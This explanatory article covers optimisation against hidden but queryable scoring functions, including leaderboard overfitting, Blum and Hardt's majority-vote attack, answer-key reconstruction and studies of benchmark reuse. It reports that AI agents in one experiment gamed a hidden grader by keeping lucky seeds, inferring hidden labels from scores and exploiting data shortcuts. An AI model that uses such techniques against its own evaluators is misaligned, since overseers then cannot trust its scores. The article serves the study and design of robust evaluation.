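# Optimisation against queryable but hidden scoring functions

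## What a queryable but hidden scoring function is

A scoring function takes a submission and returns a number, a rank or a verdict. It is queryable but hidden when people can submit work and see the result but cannot inspect the rule or answer key behind it. Examples include the server that ranks entries in a machine learning contest and the automatic grader that scores an AI agent's attempts at a research task. Credit scores and search rankings fit the description more loosely. In all these cases, someone can see a score, change something and try again. A score that rises over many tries may reflect better work or only the number of tries.

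The aim is whatever the owner of the score wants it to measure, such as skill on new cases or a borrower's likelihood of repaying. The optimiser is the person, firm, program or AI agent that changes its submissions to raise the score. The term includes people acting in good faith, such as a researcher who trains five versions of a model and keeps the best-scoring one. A query is one submission together with the feedback it returns, and a query is adaptive when the optimiser chose it based on earlier feedback. The query budget is the number of queries the optimiser may make. Statisticians have studied the same exchange under another name, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes it as an interaction between an algorithm that holds a sample of data and an analyst who repeatedly asks questions about it.

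*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) gives a more formal version in its proposal for assignments on which students may use AI as they like. The setup consists of a hidden development benchmark, an evaluator that scores submissions on it, a query budget q, and a map ψ that reduces the full scores to what the student sees. The map might reveal a pass or fail, a coarse score band or a place on a leaderboard. Under the proposal, it should never reveal the hidden inputs or the errors on individual cases. The final grade comes from a separate benchmark.

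### Three conditions of access

An optimiser that can read the scorer does not need to query it, because it can compute its own scores as often as it likes and see exactly where it lost marks. If it can only query the scorer, it has to learn about the scorer entirely from the feedback it gets back. If it can do neither before the final judgement, it learns nothing about the scorer until its work is finished.

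One organisation can use all of these conditions at once. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning benchmarks, publishes some tasks for anyone to download. It keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, whose scores it publishes, and a private set that only a few trusted parties can access. During its 2025 contest, ARC Prize based the public standings on the semi-private set, then used the private set to pick the winners. Entrants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

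The same layering appears inside single experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models. The agents could read a briefing that named benchmarks and set out the rules, and they could query a separate evaluator that returned scores but no test examples. The briefing did not mention a further benchmark, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing that benchmark's data.

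These boundaries can shift over time. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to the company that runs it. The company agrees to retain nothing, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible, which is why it calls the tasks "semi-private". Some parts of a scorer can also be visible while others are hidden. For example, contest entrants can often see the test cases and lack only the correct answers.

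### Four cases compared

*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, was the first paper to state the leaderboard problem formally. In the typical contest it describes, entrants submit only a list of predicted labels, not the program that produced them. Hosts usually limit the number of submissions. One DrivenData contest allows three a day, according to the forum thread *Will there be a hidden private test set*. On Kaggle, the best-known contest platform, entrants get a score and a rank soon after each submission, according to a guide published by Packt.

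Graders for AI agents can allow far more submissions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents search for ways to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's supervision. They removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment but let the agents send an unlimited number of submissions to a remote server that scored their predictions.

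With credit scores and search rankings, the submission is a person's credit record or a web page, and a query consists of changing it and checking the new score or ranking. Both scoring functions are partly disclosed. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, publishes the main categories of information that go into them and their approximate weights, such as about 35% for payment history. It also maintains several versions of the score, and different lenders use different ones. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* gives site owners advice and mentions "many ranking signals", but gives no formula for combining them.

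| Case | What is hidden | What a query costs | What comes back | How fast | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest test server | The correct answers to the test cases | One of a small daily allowance, often | A score and a place on the public leaderboard | Soon after submission, depending on the computation | Anyone who has entered |
| Hidden grader for an AI agent, as in Wen and colleagues | The correct labels | Computing time, about 22 dollars per agent-hour; no cap on submissions | The share of a performance gap that the method closed | After a training run of under two hours | The agents in the experiment |
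| Credit score from FICO | The exact formula | A real change in the credit record | A number, most often from 300 to 850; lenders also receive the main reasons for it | Slowly, since the record has to change first | Consumers about themselves, lenders about applicants |
| Search ranking at Google | The ranking signals' exact combination | An edit to a page | The page's position in the results | From a few hours to several months | Anyone with a website |

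These cases differ more in the cost and speed of a query than in how secret the scoring function is. Google advises site owners to wait a few weeks before judging whether a change helped. An agent with a fast grader and no limit on queries can make a great many in that time.

### Answer keys and rules

Some hidden scorers hold a finite answer key. A contest server might store 4,000 cases with their correct answers, and a submission's score is then its average over those 4,000. What the organiser usually wants to know is the population score, the average the same submission would get over endless new cases from the same source. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, define it as an expected value over the distribution that supplied the test cases. The sampling gap is the difference:

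sampling gap = score on the reused test set − population score

A reused test set is a fixed set of cases used to score many submissions. A fresh test set consists of new cases from the same source that have not influenced any submission.

Other scorers apply a fixed rule. A credit formula, for example, takes one record and returns one number. It does not average over a set of test cases, so it has no sampling gap. The formula may still predict badly if the lender fitted it to too few past borrowers, but that is a proxy gap, because the fault lies in the rule as a measure of the aim. Graders for AI agents come in both kinds. Some compare predictions with stored labels, and others check the work against a hidden list of requirements.

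### Three failures

The sampling gap can grow even if nobody learns any of the answers. Suppose an optimiser submits twenty sets of coin-toss answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Every set has a population score of 50%, but the best of the twenty will typically get about 59 right. The nine extra points come from chance matches with this test's answers and would vanish on a fresh test set. Adaptive queries can inflate the score much further.

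Reconstruction means working out the hidden answers or rule from the scores returned. On the same 100-question test, an optimiser can change only its first answer. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. Repeating this for each question reveals the whole key in about a hundred submissions, with no knowledge of the subject. A rule can be reconstructed in a similar way. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 20,000 and accepts an otherwise identical one with 40,000. Someone who can submit invented applications can try 30,000 next and keep halving the interval, locating the threshold to within about 20 after ten queries.

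The proxy gap is the difference between doing well by the population score and achieving the aim. Suppose a test measures how well programs find pneumonia in chest scans, and most of the scans of sick patients come from one hospital whose machine prints a small mark in the corner. A program that looks only for the mark will score well on the test set, and equally well on endless new scans from the same hospitals, without having learnt anything about lungs. Fixed rules have the same weakness. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

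These failures can cause one another, which is a reason to distinguish them. An optimiser that has reconstructed an answer key can submit it and get full marks, and a fresh test set will then reveal a huge sampling gap. Fresh scans from the same hospitals would not expose the program that reads the mark. With a fixed rule, learning the threshold does harm only when an applicant uses it to qualify without becoming more likely to repay, which is a proxy gap. All of these failures can occur in one experiment. The agents that Wen and colleagues ran kept lucky random seeds, inferred hidden labels from the returned score and exploited shortcuts in the data.

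Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It usually refers to the proxy gap. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) frames it in those terms, as the collapse of a metric that someone chose to stand in for a goal and then made into a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms:

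- regressional, where the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as with height and basketball;
- extremal, where hard optimisation reaches a range in which the usual correlation no longer holds;
- causal, where pushing up the proxy does not move the goal because the one does not cause the other;
- adversarial, where other parties game the proxy.

Usage of the term "Goodhart's law" varies, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting, the fitting of accidental features of a finite sample, as an instance of the law. It models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is a discrepancy. ξ can come from a small test set or from a badly chosen measure, so the law can easily cover both. The narrower usage, which excludes overfitting, is more practical because adding test cases reduces only the discrepancy that comes from sampling.

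### Why hide the scorer, and why answer at all

An optimiser that can read the answer key can copy it, and full marks are then no evidence of skill. ARC Prize makes it a design principle that the test taker "must not know what the test will be". Similarly, if the scoring rule is public, people can optimise directly for whatever it counts. Hiding the scorer is only a partial defence, though. Allouah and Duchi point out that once developers use test-set feedback to choose models, the models and the test set are no longer independent, even if nobody ever sees a test example.

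Withholding all feedback would be the obvious remedy, but people improve things by trying them and looking at the result. Statistical doctrine once prescribed keeping test sets locked away. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, machine learning practitioners did the opposite, and competition over the resulting scores became the main way the field advanced. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, finds a related remedy, pre-registration, too restrictive for most modern work because researchers must fix their whole analysis in advance. A search engine can hardly withhold feedback, because the ranking is its product and anyone who runs a search can see where a page stands.

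The owner of a score has to decide how much to reveal, because feedback that helps an honest entrant see which change worked also helps a dishonest one find out which guess was right. Organisers make different choices. ARC Prize tells model providers that its evaluations are not a development tool and not to expect repeated rounds of optimisation against them. *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for data-science agents, is more permissive during development. It returns a single number when an agent asks for validation, then runs the agent's final submission once on a hidden test split.

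The choice also affects what the score measures. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for AI agents, checks each piece of work against a hidden rubric and passes it only if it satisfies every item. An agent allowed one submission gets no feedback, while an agent allowed two gets feedback based on the rubric if its first attempt fails, and may then revise its work and resubmit. The two-submission version also tests whether the agent can learn from criticism, but it reveals part of the rubric.

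## How repeated queries inflate a score

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and someone answers each by tossing a coin. The population score is 50%, but the score on this particular test will differ slightly by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the population score and n is the number of questions. Here it is 0.005, or half a percentage point, so about 95% of coin-toss submissions will score between 49% and 51%.

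A single submission is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so its sampling gap is zero on average. A bigger test narrows the typical gap, although halving it takes four times as many questions. When the optimiser can submit repeatedly and act on the scores, the gap tends to inflate its score.

### The best of many submissions

The simplest way to use repeated queries is to keep the best of k coin-toss submissions, as in the earlier example with 100 questions. The chance that a given submission scores at least t standard errors above 50% falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of k submissions scores about t standard errors above 50%, where k × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln k), so the gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of k.

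This formula slightly overestimates the maximum for realistic numbers of submissions. With k = 1,000 it gives 3.7 standard errors, while the average maximum of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is 3.24. With a standard error of half a percentage point, the best of 1,000 submissions should score about 50 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 51.6%. More submissions add very little: the best of 10,000 should score about 51.9%, and the best of a million about 52.4%.

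### The majority-vote attack

An optimiser that keeps only its best submission makes no use of the other 999 scores. *The Ladder* describes an attack that does use them, and it requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k random lists of answers and note the scores.
2. Throw away every list that scored below half.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give.
4. Submit the list made up of those answers.

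On yes-or-no questions, a list of answers that scores 49.5% is as useful as one that scores 50.5%, because reversing every answer turns the lower score into the higher one. A stronger version of the attack therefore reverses the lists that score below 50% and then takes a majority vote across all k lists.

With 1,000 random lists and the same 10,000 questions, every list scores at least 50% after the reversals. The average excess over 50% equals the mean absolute chance deviation, which for a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. Here that is 0.4 percentage points, so each list has a 50.4% chance of being right on any given question.

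Now count the votes on one question. The right answer gets 504 of the 1,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 / 2, or about 15.8 votes. It wins if it gets more than 500. The average is 4 votes above that line, which is about 0.25 standard deviations, and a normal variable clears a line 0.25 standard deviations below its average about 60% of the time. The majority vote should therefore score about 60%. In general,

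score of the majority vote ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The population score of the majority vote is still 50%, because each list's answer to a new question is a coin toss, and so the majority is also right half the time. The whole ten-point difference is therefore sampling gap. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of submissions, always with 10,000 questions and a population score of 50%.

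| Random submissions | Best single score | Majority vote, low scorers discarded | Majority vote, low scorers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% | 78.8% |

The attack's only adaptive step is the final submission, since the optimiser can write all 1,000 random lists before it sees any scores. That step gains so much because it combines evidence from every score. A list with a 50.4% chance of being right on any one question is nearly useless by itself. But all the lists lean slightly towards the same answer key, so their leanings add up, while their unrelated errors partly cancel. The right answer's average lead in the vote grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √k.

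Selecting the best-scoring submission does not combine the leanings of different submissions. To reach 60% by luck alone, a coin-toss submission would have to score 20 standard errors above its population score. An optimiser would need to try more than 10^88 such submissions, on average, to get one that does.

Blum and Hardt tested the version that discards low scorers on a simulated contest with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. Without knowing which 4,000 counted, the attacker produced a final submission with a strongly inflated leaderboard score that did about as well as chance on the other 8,000 labels. Blum and Hardt also proved that, with probability at least two-thirds, the attack beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The proof holds even if each returned score is off by as much as 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 test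 cases.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Statisticians have a standard way to allow for many submissions. Hoeffding's inequality says that a submission's score on n random cases will miss its population score by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k submissions, they add up the k probabilities, a step known as the union bound:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n).

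With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 cases, this gives 95% confidence that every score is within 2.3 points of its population score. The best of 1,000 coin-toss submissions, at 51.6%, is within that margin. The majority vote's score is off by ten points, and by Hoeffding's inequality an error that large has a probability below 10^−86.

The inequality is correct, but it does not apply to the majority vote. It treats the submission as fixed and the test cases as a random draw, so that each case is a new trial. The optimiser built the majority vote from scores on the same cases, so a different draw would have moved some of the lists to the other side of 50% and changed the final submission.

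Counting one extra submission does not repair the bound, because the optimiser used the feedback to choose that submission from an enormous set. Each of the 1,000 scores led the optimiser either to keep a list or to reverse it, so up to 2^1,000 majority votes were possible before the scores came in. Replacing k with 2^1,000 in the formula widens the 95% margin from 2.3 points to about 19, and the attack's ten points fall within it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) use a general form of this counting argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If b bits are enough to describe all the feedback so far, there are at most 2^b possible next steps, and the probability of error grows by a factor of at most 2^b. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so a term of log k for fixed submissions becomes about k for adaptive ones.

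The same problem affects scientific research. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the theory of statistical inference assumes researchers choose their hypotheses before they gather data, but in practice they explore the data and form new hypotheses as they go. The Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests rises, covers only the tests researchers ran, not those they would have run if earlier results had been different. Ullman stresses in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* that researchers can therefore overfit without malice or error, even when they faithfully apply significance tests and corrections for multiple comparisons.

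### Freedman's paradox

Ordinary data analysis can follow the same steps as the majority-vote attack, even though nobody enters a serious contest with random guesses. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman simulated data in which none of the explanatory variables had any relationship with the outcome. He selected the variables that looked statistically significant, then fitted a regression to them using the same data. The regression showed significant relationships where none existed, a result now known as Freedman's paradox.

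The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues adapts his simulation to an analyst who trains on 10,000 cases and holds back another 10,000 as a holdout set, or test set. Each case has 10,000 numerical variables and a label of +1 or −1. A random generator produced the variables and labels independently, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new cases.

The analyst first measures how strongly each variable correlates with the label in the training data, then checks the correlation in the holdout data. The analyst keeps a variable if both correlations have the same sign and each is at least one standard error from zero. The analyst then picks the remaining variables with the strongest training correlations and combines them in a simple vote, in which each variable counts for or against a label according to the sign of its correlation. Finally, the analyst measures the accuracy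 of the vote on the holdout data.

With 500 variables, accuracy on the holdout set averaged more than 63% over 100 runs. Accuracy on the training set was similar, but on fresh data it was 50%.

The reasoning behind the majority vote also explains this figure, with the random variables in place of the random lists and the check on the holdout set in place of the scores. About 5% of the variables, or 500 of the 10,000, will survive both checks by chance. Their correlations with the holdout labels average about 1.5 standard errors. When these 500 variables vote, their small chance correlations add up to an expected accuracy of about 63% on the holdout set.

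The example is worrying because the analyst appears to be careful. Checking each variable on held-back data is sensible, and agreement between the training and holdout results would normally be reassuring. The mistake is using the same held-back data again to judge the finished classifier. According to Dwork and colleagues, cross-validation and the bootstrap, two common ways of re-splitting or resampling data, would not have fixed this, because the analyst would still be selecting variables and judging the result on the same data. They designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to deal with the problem by limiting what the analyst learns from the holdout set.

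Practitioners reuse holdout data in many ways, such as tuning a model's settings, deciding when to stop training, and choosing which models to combine into an ensemble. Each use can pass information about the test cases into the next submission.

### How large a test set adaptive queries need

Computer scientists study the general problem using statistical queries. A statistical query is a request for the population average of a quantity that anyone can compute from a single case. A submission's accuracy is one example, since it is the fraction of cases the submission gets right. The owner of the test set holds n cases and must answer k queries, each to within α of the population average.

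*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares how many cases the owner needs. The formulas in the table leave out constants and minor factors, so they show how that number grows but not the exact test size needed.

| Queries | What the owner returns | Cases needed | Growth when queries rise from 1,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The raw average on the test set | log k / α² | 1.7 times |
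| Adaptive | The raw average on the test set | k / α² | 100 times |
| Adaptive | The average plus calibrated random noise | √k / α² | 10 times |

The requirement for raw averages follows from attacks of the kind above. After about α²n random queries, an analyst can construct one whose test-set average is off from the population average by α. Noise helps because it makes the owner's answers depend less on any particular case. Bassily and colleagues use a strict version of this property, differential privacy, under which changing one case barely alters the probability of any answer. They prove that if a differentially private method gives answers close to the test-set averages, those answers will also be close to the population averages. This protection makes each answer less precise, because the answer contains some deliberate error.

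For k queries to a test of n examples, *Climbing a shaky ladder* puts the error at about √(log k / n) if the queries are fixed in advance, and the best known guarantee for adaptive queries at about k^(1/4)/√n when k is no larger than n. Raw averages can give a much larger error, about √(k/n).

A short exchange between the optimiser and the scorer is enough to cause most of this damage. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) sorts queries into rounds, where the optimiser sends all the queries in a round before seeing any of that round's answers. With two or more rounds, the error of a suitably rounded raw average is at most of order √(k/n). The majority-vote attack reaches that order in two rounds, the first for the random lists and the second for the final vote, so further rounds can raise the error by at most a constant factor.

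The rounding in that result is necessary. If the owner returned exact averages, an analyst could assign every possible case a distinctive decimal value, ask for the average, and read from its digits which cases the test set contains. A second query could then exploit those cases.

Tests with more than two possible answers, or classes, per question are harder to overfit, because ruling out one class doesn't reveal the right one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds in theory and in experiments that extra classes reduce overfitting. Its theory assumes that the analyst starts with no idea which class is right. An analyst with a good classifier can narrow the likely classes for each case, and the paper's experiments test ways of doing this. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later worked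 out how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes, queries and test cases.

### The limit near n² queries

Adding noise lets the owner answer about n² adaptive queries accurately and in reasonable time. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no method that runs in reasonable time can accurately answer more than about n³. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered that limit to about n², which adding noise already achieves.

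In both proofs, an analyst works out which cases the owner holds by using a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing piracy. A film distributor can put a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, so that a pirated copy can be traced to a customer even if several customers mix their copies together. In the proofs, every possible case in the population is like a customer, and the owner's test cases are like the pirates. The owner has to rely on the test cases to answer accurately, so the analyst can gradually identify them from the answers. After identifying nearly all of them, the analyst can easily ask a question on which the test cases are unrepresentative of the population.

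Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to identify each case, so identifying the whole set takes about n³. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that identifies the whole set with about n² queries.

The n² limit rests on several assumptions:

- The owner's method is efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of cases and the number of variables per case.
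- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The analyst uses encryption to prevent the owner from evaluating a query on cases outside the test set.
- The data have enough variables that the number of possible cases grows faster than any polynomial in n. Otherwise, a large test set could simply cover the population.
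- The analyst is trying to make the owner fail and knows the population from which the cases came.
- The owner has to answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm escapes the limit by giving a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

If each case has at least about n² variables, Steinke and Ullman can drop the first two assumptions, and the limit holds even against an owner with unlimited computing power. Hardt and Ullman give genetic studies as a real example of data with far more variables than cases, since a study may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. With fewer variables, methods too slow for practical use can answer exponentially many adaptive queries.

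Critics have objected most to the assumption that the analyst knows the whole population, since someone who does has little reason to query a sample of it. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) removes this advantage by having one algorithm choose the population and another, which receives no information from the first, ask the queries. The n² limit for efficient methods still holds, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. The paper also shows that any attack built like the known ones would need this assumption, and that no attack of this kind can defeat a data owner with unlimited computing power. A slow method might therefore be able to answer far more than n² queries from an analyst without inside knowledge.

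Owners have to randomise their answers to get near the limit. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after roughly n queries.

When the owner wants high precision, the number of cases noise requires also exceeds the proven minimum. Noise requires about √k/α² cases to answer k queries within a tolerance of α. For data with enough variables, the proven minimum is about √k/α + 1/α², according to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), which calls closing the gap a central question. With 10,000 queries and a tolerance of one percentage point, the formulas give a million cases and 20,000 cases respectively, ignoring constant factors.

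For a test set of 10,000 cases, n² is 100 million queries, far more than a typical contest receives. But if the owner returns raw scores, 1,000 queries are enough to add ten points to a worthless submission. A determined optimiser can gain that much, but people who are trying to build good models may inflate their scores far less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

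## Why reused benchmarks have often stayed informative

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets for almost ten years. They could check their scores as often as they liked, with no noise added. In the worst case, that much reuse would have made the scores almost meaningless, but two studies that year found far less damage than theory allows.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

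In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Programs sort tiny pictures into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and larger photographs into a thousand in ImageNet. The team drew 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 from the collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the old ones, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then ran old and new models on both versions of each test set.

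Every model did worse on the new images.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

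A drop of this kind has three possible parts:

old score − new score = sampling gap on the old test set + difference in difficulty between the two sources + chance error on the new test set.

Chance matters little here, since it accounts for only about one point either way. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came out of more years of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most on new images if tuning had inflated the scores. Instead they lost less, as each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.11. The ranking of the models hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already reported that the best models increased their lead on new CIFAR-10 images.

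The slope of 1.69 is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores near 100% have little room to differ and a harder test spreads them out. The team got a better fit on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p) and so stretches differences near the top. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main results all fell by similar amounts, between 0.42 and 0.47. A harder test alone is enough to produce this pattern. The heavily tuned models still did no worse than the others, but a small sampling gap could easily go undetected.

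The new ImageNet images were probably harder. The team recorded what share of workers picked each photograph as an example of its class, then assembled three test sets with different average shares. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the lowest average share and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest, although all the labels were correct. How the images were filtered therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

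Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design could miss overfitting if tuning had raised every model's score by the same few points, because the ranking and the slope would look the same. To rule that out, they would have needed new cases from exactly the same source, which they did not have.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle shuffles the test set for each contest and divides it into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public score until the contest ends, so the public part is a reused test set and the private part is close to a fresh one.

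*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the largest contest scored by accuracy, entrants made 35,247 submissions against 249,344 public cases, and the two scores were almost the same. On a yes-or-no test of the same size, a majority-vote attack with that many submissions would raise the score of random guesses from 50% to about 62%.

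A speech-recognition contest reused its test set more heavily, with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases, but the top tenth of submissions still scored about a point higher on the private part than on the public part. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth scored about a point higher on the public part than on the private part. Across the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps between public and private scores. The organisers of one confirmed that its split was not properly random. The others had very small test sets or, in one case, about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

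Roelofs and colleagues found smaller effects when they looked more closely. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of its errors would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the biggest contests, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as one would expect if entrants were overfitting mildly. But the calculation assumes a separate random split for every submission. All the submissions actually share one split, so similar models can all show the same large gap by chance. And with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a trivial difference counts as statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point.

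The contests were a fairly protected setting. *The Ladder* says that Kaggle limits how often entrants can resubmit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores, and also mentions forum complaints about inflated public scores. The private score decides who wins, so an entrant gains nothing by overfitting to the public score. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable, but their evidence comes from contests that already had limits, so it can't show what would happen without them. Their study also doesn't cover contests to predict quantities rather than classes. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a more recent analysis of Kaggle's data, finds that public and private scores still generally move together, with considerable variance.

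### Developers who follow only the leader

One explanation for this record is that developers ignore most of the feedback they get. Unlike the majority-vote attacker, who uses every score, a typical developer drops an idea that fails and builds on whichever model scores best. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements are unknowingly following something like their Ladder algorithm.

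Suppose a developer makes 1,000 submissions, at most ten of them set a record, and the developer uses no other information from the scores. There are then about 10²³ possible histories of feedback, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for the majority vote. With 10,000 test cases, this reduces the 95% margin from 19 points to about five.

It is hard to establish whether people really behave like this, because they rarely publish their failed attempts. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) call a related idea ultimately untestable, namely that developers take little from papers more than a year or two old. Allouah and Duchi show that the protection can also weaken on leaderboards with several criteria, because many more submissions can be the best on at least one of them.

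### Models that make the same mistakes

Submitting many nearly identical models to a benchmark gives little more chance of a lucky score than submitting one, because a test set that happens to suit one will suit the rest. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how similar real classifiers are. Across 66 ImageNet models, pairs were either both right or both wrong about an image 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors.

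They then asked how many models a researcher could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have 95% confidence that every score was within one point of its population score. The ordinary union bound gives 257,397 models, assuming that each is right 75.6% of the time. Accounting for the models' measured similarity raises the limit about fourfold. The limit rises to around 100 million under the stronger assumption that every image is either easy enough for all the models to get right or hard enough that they err independently. Real models don't quite fit this assumption because they also share mistakes on the hard images.

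These figures apply to models that the researcher chose before seeing any scores, and a quarter of a million such models is more than most people need. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps with adaptive queries if a small set of models can stand in for all those the researcher might have built, but they did not measure whether such a set exists. They also examined an automatic search that used scores to choose its next designs for CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search agreed 97.5% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if models of the same accuracy made independent errors.

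The similarity between submitted models explains why ordinary researchers do little damage to a benchmark, but it doesn't protect against someone who chooses to submit varied predictions. The majority-vote attack, for example, uses random lists of predictions that agree with one another only half the time.

### Methods that fit in a short description

A modern classifier has millions of adjustable numbers, but the method that produced it may take only a few lines to describe. This matters because of a simple bound. Suppose the test set can influence the final model only through one message from a list of M, and somebody fixed both the list and the way of turning messages into models before seeing the test set. At most M models are then possible, and the union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

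sampling gap ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n),

or roughly √(log M / 2n) when M is large. The number of queries does not appear in the formula. A researcher could run a million experiments, and if the result fitted into 100 bits, the gap on 10,000 test cases would still be at most about six points at 95% confidence.

Arora and Zhang applied the idea to two ImageNet models, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. They imagined a referee who knew everything about machine learning up to when the test set was created, but nothing later, and who had to reproduce each model from written instructions. The instructions could mention older techniques by name but had to spell out newer ones, since a newer technique might have become popular because it did well on that test set. The descriptions came to between 362 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted the information in English text and whether the referee already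 knew how to reproduce AlexNet.

ResNet-152's top five guesses missed the correct class on 4.49% of the test images. The bound puts its population error rate below 7.39% with the shortest description and below 9.49% with the longest. This rules out a collapse in accuracy on new images, but the population error rate could still be twice the measured one. Also, no referee actually tried to follow the instructions.

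### A test with AI agents

AI agents make the sleeping referee more practical, because a researcher can start a fresh agent with no memory of earlier work. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, built their experiments on this. All their agents ran on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, and worked on eight datasets:

- census records, for predicting income;
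- synthetic gene-expression data;
- sentences from film reviews, for judging sentiment;
- CIFAR-10;
- ImageNet;
- CIFAR-100 images, for training an image generator;
- human preferences between chatbot answers;
- WikiText-103, a collection of text for training language models.

In the first experiment, an "explorer" agent wrote training code, submitted models and received a numerical score on a validation set whose cases it could not see. Neutral instructions told it to try a range of approaches. The validation set served as the reused test set, and a separate holdout set, which no agent ever saw, served as the fresh test set. The validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets, over as many as several hundred attempts per task.

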